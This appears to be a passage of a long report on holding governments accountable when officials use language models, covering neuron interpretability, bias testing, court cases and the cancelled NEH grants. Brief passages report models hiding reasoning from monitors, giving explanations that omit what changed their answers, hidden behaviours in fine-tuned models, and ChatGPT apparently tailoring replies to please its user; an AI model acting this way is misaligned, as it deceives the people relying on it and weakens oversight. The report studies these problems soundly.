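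Much of the recent progress concerns neurons, the small units in a network that each output a number. Researchers had long believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. Counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had rated only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the new claim a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job.

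Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. The neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for both the writer of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. The two triggers are unrelated, but the neuron's contribution is easy to describe. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used neurons to trace the path from a prompt to an answer. Researchers had previously done this by training a second program to extract more readable units.

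A list of what each neuron does still does not explain a refusal. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that only a few of a model's neurons matter much at any one moment. A pseudonymous forum post, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), replies that the paper measured this in only one model. The post compared 23 open-weight models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The post is only one informal study, but if it is right, the most capable models will also take the most work to explain.

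The leading laboratories have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from reverse-engineering models to solving practical problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason for the change is concern that models' written reasoning will become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

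Written reasoning is the only evidence of this kind that an official can read without special tools, and it may be getting worse. The methods that are improving require access to the model's internals and people who know how to use them. They are also better at answering narrow questions, such as whether race affected a score, than at fully explaining a decision. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An agency could run a similar check before accepting a contractor's modified version of an open-weight model.

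### What outsiders can learn about a secret model

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a proprietary model without seeing its weights, because a swap test needs only the model's outputs. Gaebler and colleagues ran such a test on real job applications obtained through a public-records request. To check that the altered names and pronouns signalled the intended race and sex, they asked the models to identify both for each applicant. The models' answers matched the intended ones at rates usually above 90 per cent.

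The number of files a tester needs depends mainly on the size of the gap. If d is the share of files whose result changes with the name, then for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent level of significance:

files needed ≈ 7.8 × d ÷ gap²

In the earlier example, the result changed in 14 per cent of files and the gap was four points. A tester would need about 680 files, each in two versions, which is well within the means of a university or a newspaper. If the result still changed in 14 per cent of files but the gap were one point, the tester would need about 11,000 files, because a gap a quarter of the size requires sixteen times as many.

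Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a tester runs 3,000 files through a model and sees no serious error, she can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about one in 1,000. An agency with 100,000 cases a year might still make up to 100 serious errors annually.

A larger difficulty is that outsiders seldom have access to the system the agency uses. They may know that it runs on GPT-4o, say, but not which instructions, documents and software surround it, and the Home Office has refused to publish the prompt for its asylum tool. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that these details matter a great deal, since adding a description of the employer produced a gap in models that had looked fair without it. A test of the model alone could therefore miss bias that appears in use, or find bias that the agency's prompt has removed.

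Testers also find only biases linked to the features they think to vary, as the penalty on dialect showed. They usually can't establish where a bias came from without the training data and earlier versions of the model.

A law that requires testing may produce little of it. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The auditor must publish how often the tool selects people of each race and sex. But according to Gaebler and colleagues, employers decide whether the law covers them and have no duty to act on a disparity. Only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

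### Two court cases about secret scores

American courts faced the problem of secrecy before agencies began using language models. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had considered a report from COMPAS, the program that scores the risk of reoffending. The maker of COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the program had weighed the information about him. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the score had not determined the sentence. The court also required future reports to warn judges that the method was secret and that studies suggested such scores might rate minority offenders' risk too high.

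Teachers in Houston had more success in challenging a secret model. Their school district used a program from the software company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and a low score could lead to dismissal. SAS kept its formulas and code secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district had also told them that correcting one score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everybody. In 2017, a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right. The judge held that SAS was entitled to its trade secrets, but that the district might then have to stop dismissing people based on secret formulas. The district settled and agreed not to use scores that teachers couldn't verify as grounds for dismissal.

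The man facing prison thus got less protection than the teachers facing dismissal. This is partly because his score was one of several factors the sentencing judge considered, while a teacher's score could decide whether they kept their job. *Loomis* also carries more authority, since it comes from a state's highest court, while the Houston decision was a trial court's preliminary ruling in a case that never went to trial.

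The reasoning in *Loomis* applies poorly to language models. COMPAS used a fixed list of questions, so a defendant could at least check for wrong answers. A language model's output may depend on anything in its input, including the dialect used in the file, the order of the pages and the official's prompt. A claimant could confirm every fact in her file and still miss much of what might have affected the output.

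The Houston standard is easier to apply because it depends on whether someone can verify the result. If SAS had published its formulas, a statistician could have recalculated a teacher's score and seen how each part contributed. A language model's published weights would allow the recalculation but would not show how each part contributed. Recalculation alone would still be useful, and whether a claimant can do it depends on the model's owner and the agency.

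### What open weights solve

If an agency uses an open-weight model and releases the prompt, the documents and the settings, a claimant's expert can run the claimant's file again. Models choose words partly at random, so the expert could run it 100 times to see how often the result changes. If the model recommended refusal 98 times, the result would be stable, and the expert could look for its cause by changing parts of the file. If it recommended refusal only 55 times, the model was almost as likely not to recommend refusal, which might be the claimant's best ground of appeal.

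Open weights also let an agency keep the same version for as long as it likes, so its test results stay valid. Researchers can examine the model's activations and edit them, as Karvonen and Marks did, without the owner's permission. For decisions that people can appeal years later, these are strong reasons to prefer an open-weight model even if a proprietary one is somewhat more accurate.

A model that anyone can download can still be inscrutable. Its owner may also have kept the training data secret, which makes the source of a bias hard to find. A few developers also publish the data and code, including AI2, whose OLMo models were part of Young's test. But if a contractor has trained the model further, the agency is no longer using the published weights. The agency also has to run the model securely itself, which takes staff that many public bodies lack.

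Openness also has a drawback, because an applicant with a good lawyer could test drafts of her statement on the agency's model until one produced a favourable assessment. Keeping the weights secret makes this harder, though not impossible if the same model is on sale to the public. Preventing such testing would be a poor reason for secrecy where the law specifies exactly what an applicant must prove, since she is entitled to present her case as well as she can.

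### When the supplier changes the model

The owner of a proprietary model can replace it, change its standing instructions or stop offering it. This can make earlier tests out of date and leave an appeal tribunal with a recommendation that nobody can reproduce. Even if researchers could interpret models perfectly, they couldn't examine a version that the owner had deleted.

Control over a model can also become a political dispute. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after talks broke down over the company's demand for safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California called the label "illegal and baseless" in August 2026. In September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, according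 to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

For ordinary casework, a contract can deal with most of this. It can specify the model version, require notice before any change, give the agency time to repeat its tests, and keep the old version available until the period for appeals has passed. In the United States, a memorandum on AI procurement issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, addresses some of these issues. Memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025 tells agencies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier and bars suppliers from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent.

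### What governments must disclose

Britain has a public register of algorithms, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Each record covers what the tool does, who supplied it, how officials use its output and what risks the department has identified. Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, though departments have published more since. The standard is a policy rather than a statute, so a person whose case involved an unregistered tool can't simply sue to enforce it. It also doesn't cover an official who pastes a file into a chatbot on her own initiative.

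American agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Another OMB memorandum, M-25-21, also from April 2025, sets stricter rules for "high-impact" uses. A use counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The requirements include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

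Whether a system falls into the stricter category depends largely on the words "principal basis". In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency could use similar reasoning for a model that only summarises claims, even though the biases in Rickman's study of care records appeared in summaries.

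Even when an agency discloses a tool, it may not have kept the evidence about a particular case. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports new guidance on when agencies must keep material from their use of AI. The National Archives has no single rule for all cases, so an agency may have to decide which prompts and outputs to preserve. If it keeps neither, a claimant can learn from the inventory that the agency used a model, but not what the model contributed to the refusal of her claim.

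The newest American purchasing rules deal with political slant. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under OMB's memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, agencies must write these principles into their contracts. They must also obtain basic documents from the supplier, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report outputs that break the principles. They can ask for more, including information about system prompts and the supplier's own tests for bias, but under the president's order they should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

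The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's central purchasing, has written its own contract clause for AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to a draft because they disliked its version of the unbiased AI principles and feared it might exclude open-source AI. That exclusion would have kept agencies from buying the models that outsiders can examine most closely. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 with some of the changes industry had requested. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued its own guidance on the two principles four days later.

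Agencies may get more information about system prompts under these rules, which would be an improvement. The rules are less suited to addressing the biases researchers have found, because the president's order forbids developers to encode ideological judgments intentionally, and the penalty on dialect and the preference for women were probably accidents of training. A model could meet both principles and still treat two identical claims differently. Suppliers also give their documents to the agency, so a claimant would have to request them under freedom-of-information law, which lets agencies withhold trade secrets.

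## What accountability requires of officials and of models

Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything good about a government, from openness to low costs. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the word to a dustbin filled with good intentions and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that has done something, and the forum is a person or body that can demand an explanation, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior.

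Bovens counts a relationship as accountability only if it meets seven conditions. When a benefits agency refuses a disability claim and the claimant appeals to a tribunal, all seven are met. The agency is (1) in a relationship with the tribunal that (2) obliges it to (3) explain and justify (4) its own conduct. The tribunal can (5) ask questions, (6) pass judgment and (7) impose a consequence by overturning the refusal. A press release does not meet the conditions, because the agency chose what to put in it and no particular person or body can question the agency about it.

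Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He avoided the word "sanction" so that his definition would cover ombudsmen, who in many countries can't punish anyone but can embarrass an agency or prompt parliament to act. He also points out that an agency usually answers to several forums with different concerns. A court may ask whether one refusal was lawful, while an audit office asks whether the whole programme is worth its cost.

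### Openness, blame and compensation

Transparency helps a forum hold an agency to account, but it can't replace the forum. An agency could publish its model's weights, its prompt and every output and still be unaccountable if nobody had the power to question it. An agency can also be held to account without public disclosure, as when a judge examines secret documents in private and then rules against the agency that wrote them.

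Bovens also separates accountability from control. A rule that software must delete names before a model reads a file controls the agency's conduct in advance. Accountability comes after the agency has acted, although officials who expect to be questioned often behave better because of it.

Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or praise. An official who quietly rigs an assessment deserves blame even if nobody ever asks her about it. A minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake by a clerk he has never met, yet deserve no blame. Legal liability means that the law can make someone pay compensation or face a penalty. A government that settles a lawsuit without admitting fault may pay a great deal without having to explain what it did.

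### Whether the model has to answer

A model can meet part of Bovens's definition by producing an explanation and answering as many follow-up questions as a tribunal has. But its account of its reasons may leave out what changed its answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed. Consequences are a bigger problem, because when a company retrains or withdraws a model that has done badly, the company and its customers bear the loss. A model has no career to lose, so it lacks the incentive to read a file carefully that an official has when they may later have to defend a refusal.

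Officials can answer for a decision made with a model, so the model doesn't have to. Police officers rely on breath-testing devices whose chemistry few of them could explain. When a driver challenges the result, the prosecution can show that the device was approved, calibrated and properly used, and the people who chose the device and relied on it answer for that choice.

How well the comparison with a breath test works depends on what the agency has to justify. If an audit office asks why it used this model for 100,000 claims, the agency can reply with error rates, tests for bias and a comparison with its officials, without understanding any single output. But test results don't tell a claimant why the agency refused her. A breath test measures something the law names, whereas "the model rated this claim as weak" isn't a legal ground for refusing a benefit.

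The official therefore needs a reason from the file that would justify the refusal even without the model, such as a medical report that the claimant can work. If she has one, it matters less that the model is inscrutable. The agency may still be unable to tell why the model flagged this claimant's file and not a similar one, so it also has to test for bias across cases. Good test results can't justify the refusal if the official has no such reason.

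### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can act in ways for which nobody is responsible. His examples included a lift that adapts to its passengers and a program that diagnoses lung cancer.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. A learning machine follows patterns it has acquired from data, which no programmer wrote.
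3. So neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of what it does.

Matthias thought society would either have to stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

Language models fit the second step well, since nobody wrote their weights by hand. But Matthias was especially concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. A government office's model usually keeps the same weights until someone updates it, so the agency can test the version it will use. Tests can't cover every file, though, and the third step is still true of language models.

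The first step is the weak point because it requires too much. The owner of a dog that has already bitten two people can't predict whom it will bite next, but he is still responsible if it bites a third. Likewise, suppose tests show that a model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of eligible people, and an agency uses it on 100,000 eligible people anyway. The agency can't know which people the model will wrongly refuse, but it has knowingly accepted about 2,000 wrongful refusals. If the agency never tested the model, it is responsible for that failure too.

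The people who choose, buy and deploy a model remain responsible for it, although they may disagree about how to divide the responsibility. Rystrøm and colleagues list as candidates the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. Responsibility is easier to assign for public decisions than for a privately owned self-driving car, because a statute normally gives a particular public body the power to decide. That body has to answer to the claimant. The supplier answers separately to that body, which can pursue it for breach of contract.

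A smaller responsibility gap may remain. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) treats gaps in blame and gaps in public accountability as separate problems. An asylum authority might test a model thoroughly, train its officials well and still send a refugee home because of an error that no reasonable person would have expected. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the authority would still have to explain what happened, try to bring the refugee back and say what it would change. Matthias's argument may therefore show that nobody is to blame for some harms, but it doesn't show that nobody can be held accountable for them.

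### Too many people, or the wrong one

Governments had trouble finding out who was responsible long before they used machine learning. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes how a policy passes through committees and across many desks, while the people who shaped it move to other jobs before anyone discovers that it doesn't work.

When a government buys a model, more people contribute to each decision. An engineer at the developer chose the training data, a contractor wrote the system prompt, a procurement officer accepted the test results, a manager allowed ten minutes for each file, and a caseworker signed the letter. If the decision is bad, each of them can truthfully say that it also depended on the others.

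Bovens sets out four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member for what the whole organisation did, or each individual for their own contribution. He thinks it is usually unfair to hold any one member responsible for the whole, except perhaps in small bodies such as cabinets. Judging individuals by their own contributions is the fairest method, but someone has to establish what each person did. Courts often avoid that work by treating the organisation as the actor. A claimant can get a refusal overturned without discovering who wrote the prompt, so the problem makes it harder to punish people than to correct decisions.

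Another risk is that the human operator takes the blame for a failure they may have had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

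A caseworker could easily be blamed for a refusal she had little control over. Her name is on it, but she didn't choose the model, may never have seen its system prompt and can't give herself more time per file. Disciplining her might satisfy the public, but the same prompt would still affect every other claim.

### Robodebt: a formula anyone could check

If inscrutability were the main obstacle to accountability, a simple program should have been easy to hold to account. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran between 2015 and 2019, is a good test. The government used it to claw back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered the whole year, so the scheme simply averaged them:

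assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The formula assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the program calculates that the government overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total debt of A$5,850, even though she owes nothing. The agency then expected people like her to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old.

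The flaw was easy to find with a calculator, and people found it early. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat part-time on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. An appeal might have led to a ruling binding on every case, but the agency didn't appeal and kept using the formula. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so other claimants had little chance of learning about them.

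The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017, but its report did not settle whether the scheme was lawful. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. The government did not concede that the scheme was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued. By then, according to the judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it had wrongly demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. In 2025, it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

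Personal consequences came later still. The royal commission reported in 2023 that Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about its legal basis. Morrison rejected the finding. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left the public service.

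Robodebt had an actor and plenty of forums, but the Ombudsman did not get honest information, and the tribunal's rulings had no consequences beyond the individual case. Engstrom makes the same point about American benefits, where challenges to individual decisions do little to fix systemic problems. None of these problems came from inscrutability. Rystrøm and colleagues likewise note that systems with hand-written rules can diffuse accountability.

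But readable rules helped the scheme's opponents. Carney could compare the formula with the statute and conclude that the law didn't allow it. If a language model had estimated the debts, there would have been no formula to compare. A claimant could still have argued that the agency had no proof of her earnings, but to show that the method was wrong for everyone, she would probably have needed results from many other people's cases, which only the agency had.

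### Diella: a minister who decides nothing

Albania gave a chatbot the title of minister but made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for it. Rama promised that the chatbot, Diella, which is on the government's online services portal, would make public tenders incorruptible. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The presidential decree therefore made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The official cabinet list from the Albanian Council of Ministers also assigns him that responsibility.

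Diella's title has therefore not made it the actor in Bovens's sense. Rama has denied that it has any power, saying "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!", according to Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*. DW reports that the actress Anila Bisha sued the Council of Ministers, the state's information-technology agency, a private company and Rama over the use of her face and voice for the avatar. The government denies misusing her likeness.

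On paper, then, it is clearer who answers for Diella than for most government software, but it is much less clear that Rama has explained anything. DW found in October 2025 that the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Parliament had little chance to ask for them. When Rama presented his programme in September, he had a video of Diella shown to the chamber, opposition members protested, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The opposition also appealed to the Constitutional Court over who would be accountable for the system's decisions, according to an AFP report carried by Channels TV.

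The question will matter more if Diella starts to influence who wins contracts. Rama wants AI to handle all public procurement, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. In September 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that Diella was meant to make the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, fears it could make the state less accountable. Rigging a tender normally requires officials and bidders to collude, which is risky. If nobody could audit the system, someone might alter its code or training data to favour a bidder without leaving a trace.

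That is only a warning about what could happen. But trust in the people running the system has not improved. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation was still under way in August 2026, and Diella's development was not among the suspect contracts. The government has promised to make Diella's decisions auditable without fully explaining how Diella would oversee tenders. A losing bidder would need to know who or what scored its bid and on what grounds, and a decree that names the prime minister can't provide that information.

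### Whether people blame a machine less

Political accountability also depends on whether voters care enough to demand answers. In eight studies reported in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues had people read about hiring that discriminated against women. People were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The researchers attributed the difference to people being less likely to think that an algorithm was motivated by prejudice.

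This reaction makes some sense as a judgment about blame, because a recruiter who despises women deserves more blame than a program that copied a pattern from old files. The reaction makes much less sense as a judgment about the company, which chose the program and could have tested it. If citizens react to public agencies in the same way, an agency could reduce public anger by automating a biased process, even if the process became no fairer.

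People may react differently to a government agency than to an employer, since they can change employers more easily than welfare offices, and they expect governments to follow the law. Anger at a program can also grow with the number of victims. Engstrom notes that the Dutch child-benefits scandal reportedly brought down a government.

### Putting a name to each decision

Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for each decision, and they add that this person can't pass the responsibility to the model. An American court has already refused to let officials blame ChatGPT in the case of the cancelled humanities grants. Naming someone also gives the claimant a person to question. But an agency can easily add a name to a letter, and if it changes nothing else, it has only chosen in advance who will be blamed for failures they had little control over.

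Fourie and colleagues accept that naming someone is not enough. They think accountability is possible only where an agency already has what they call control and rigour. Control includes being able to do the work without the model, and rigour means checking its output against the original sources. Both take time. A full-time official works about 1,700 hours a year, so one person named on 100,000 decisions would have about a minute for each. At 20 minutes per decision, the agency would need around 20 people. Even then, those officials might approve outputs without really checking them.

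The named official also needs the original file and the authority to disagree with the model without being penalised for working slowly. She should have to record her own reason for the decision, and the agency should keep the prompt and the output so that a tribunal can see what influenced her. It would then be fair to ask her whether she read the medical report, but not why the model misreads such reports, since she had no way to find out.

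Somebody else should answer for that, and the agency could name a senior official who approved the model, must publish its error rates and can switch it off. This is close to the individual accountability that Bovens considers fairest, since both people answer for what they controlled. It would also help with the failure that kept Robodebt going, if a tribunal could send its findings to the senior official and require a public reply. In 2017, that official in Australia would have had to explain why the agency was still averaging annual income over 26 fortnights.

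## Whether officials can blame the model: the cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025, scholars, museums and libraries received letters cancelling more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds work in history, literature and philosophy. Two DOGE employees had chosen which grants to cancel, one of them with the help of ChatGPT. Each letter carried the name of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but he had not chosen the grants, written the letters or typed his own signature. When recipients sued, the government argued that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing.

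Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, rejected that defence on 7 May 2026 and declared the cancellations unlawful. Her 143-page *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* draws on internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Few other documents show in such detail how officials used a language model in real decisions.

### How DOGE chose the grants

Congress set up the NEH in 1965. Its chair awards grants after experts review the applications and a council of private citizens gives advice. The agency almost never took a grant back. Adam Wolfson, a longtime NEH official, could think of only "a couple" of cases in about twenty years, and in the ones he described, the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

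In January 2025, President Trump told agencies to end grants connected to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. DEI is a loose term for efforts to include people from groups that have faced discrimination. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

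Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government or judged humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "equality" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation that joined the lawsuit, points out that he did not search for "white" or "heterosexual".

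Fox then turned to grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with yes or no and be under 120 characters, or about twenty words. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

ChatGPT classified some surprising projects as DEI. It included the Boston Symphony Orchestra's plan to digitise old radio recordings of the Boston Pops because this meant "sharing valuable cultural heritage". It also included a whaling museum's plan for a pavilion with a whale skeleton, apparently because the description used the word "inclusive". For a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, its output more or less repeated the description and added "#DEI".

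ChatGPT classified discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences as related to DEI, but not a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would read books about war. This comparison is only a little like a swap test, because the descriptions differed in more than ethnicity. A project about an ethnic minority is also more likely to get a yes when the question is about DEI, so the two answers are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT was biased.

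McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, since models' replies tend to lean towards the view a prompt implies. But the wording of the question may be enough to explain the results. It included an undefined term and the words "at all", so a connection could be found in almost anything.

McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, and he later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April, he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant if the spreadsheet's explanation showed no connection with DEI. In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected McDonald's recommendation. They put about 1,477 grants on their lists for cancellation and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George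 Washington. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters from email addresses outside the NEH. One version listed McDonald as the contact, but only for urgent questions.

### The defence that ChatGPT did it

The government's lawyers argued that Fox had used ChatGPT only to identify how a grant might relate to DEI, so the government had not itself sorted grants by viewpoint. The judge likened this argument to the excuse used by comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, "The devil made me do it." She also compared the government to lawyers whom courts punish for filing briefs that cite cases invented by a chatbot.

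McMahon saw no distinction between the government and ChatGPT because DOGE had controlled the whole process. It chose the tool, wrote the question and decided that a connection with DEI would count against a grant. Fox copied the explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he used to draw up the final list. He called them an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

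Under questioning, Fox also defended some of ChatGPT's answers. One grant was for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana. Fox agreed that the film was DEI, because "It's focused on a singular race." Asked whether he had done anything to stop ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race, he said no.

The judge concluded that when the government adopts a model's classifications in an official decision, they become the government's own. On this approach, a court doesn't have to find out how the model works. DOGE had adopted ChatGPT's explanations as its own reasons, so they were good evidence of why DOGE cancelled the grants, even if they didn't reliably show how ChatGPT had reached its answers.

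An agency could accept all this and still deny that it meant to discriminate, and that denial could defeat a constitutional claim based only on unequal results. McMahon didn't have to look for a hidden purpose, because Fox's search terms and many of ChatGPT's explanations named particular groups, and Fox endorsed some of those explanations under oath.

A benefits agency's model might instead give lower ratings to claimants with Somali names without ever mentioning names in its explanations. Karvonen and Marks found this kind of omission in their hiring experiments. The refusals would still be the agency's own decisions, but the claimants would have no list of search terms or testimony like Fox's to use as evidence. The agency might then successfully argue that it didn't know about the bias, even though blaming ChatGPT failed as a defence in the grants case.

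### The three grounds of the ruling

The first ground was freedom of speech. The government doesn't have to fund anyone's research, but McMahon held that once it runs a programme to support private expression, it may not withdraw a grant because it dislikes the viewpoint. DOGE had done this to projects it associated with DEI, and had penalised recipients for their perceived association with the Biden administration. Many of the projects had nothing to do with DEI, but that made no difference because DOGE had acted on the belief that they did.

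The second was equal protection, which the Fifth Amendment requires of the federal government. DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to pick out grants to cancel. A racial classification is lawful only if it serves a compelling purpose and goes no further than that purpose requires. The government said it was rewarding merit and reducing waste. The judge answered that a project's focus on Black or Jewish people measures neither merit nor waste, and that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient test.

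DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants because Congress had given authority over them to the NEH's chair, and the president could not transfer that authority by executive order. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was purely advisory, but the emails showed Fox and Cavanaugh making the decisions and overruling the person they were supposed to advise.

This last ground does not depend on the use of AI, since the cancellations would still have been unauthorised if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application carefully and not used ChatGPT.

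### How the method came to light

American agencies must give reasons for their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can set aside an arbitrary decision. The agency has to show that it examined the relevant information and had a satisfactory explanation for what it did. Judges assess the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't defend the decision with new reasons later.

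Officials must also give their real reasons. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court considered a plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The commerce secretary said the answers would help to enforce voting rights, but the evidence suggested that he had wanted the question for other reasons and then looked for a justification. The Court rejected his explanation as contrived, because the law requires "genuine justifications for important decisions".

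To tell whether the reason given in a letter is genuine, a court needs to see how officials reached the decision. Normally it relies on the administrative record, which is supposed to include everything the officials considered, directly or indirectly. But the agency compiles this record, and courts usually presume that it is complete. If the agency leaves out a spreadsheet that casts doubt on its stated reason, the people affected may never learn that the spreadsheet exists.

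ChatGPT's role in the grant cancellations nearly stayed hidden. One version of the cancellation letter told recipients that their grants no longer met the agency's needs and priorities, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The government first gave the court a record of 27 documents, all from the NEH. None of them explained how the grants were chosen or revealed the use of AI.

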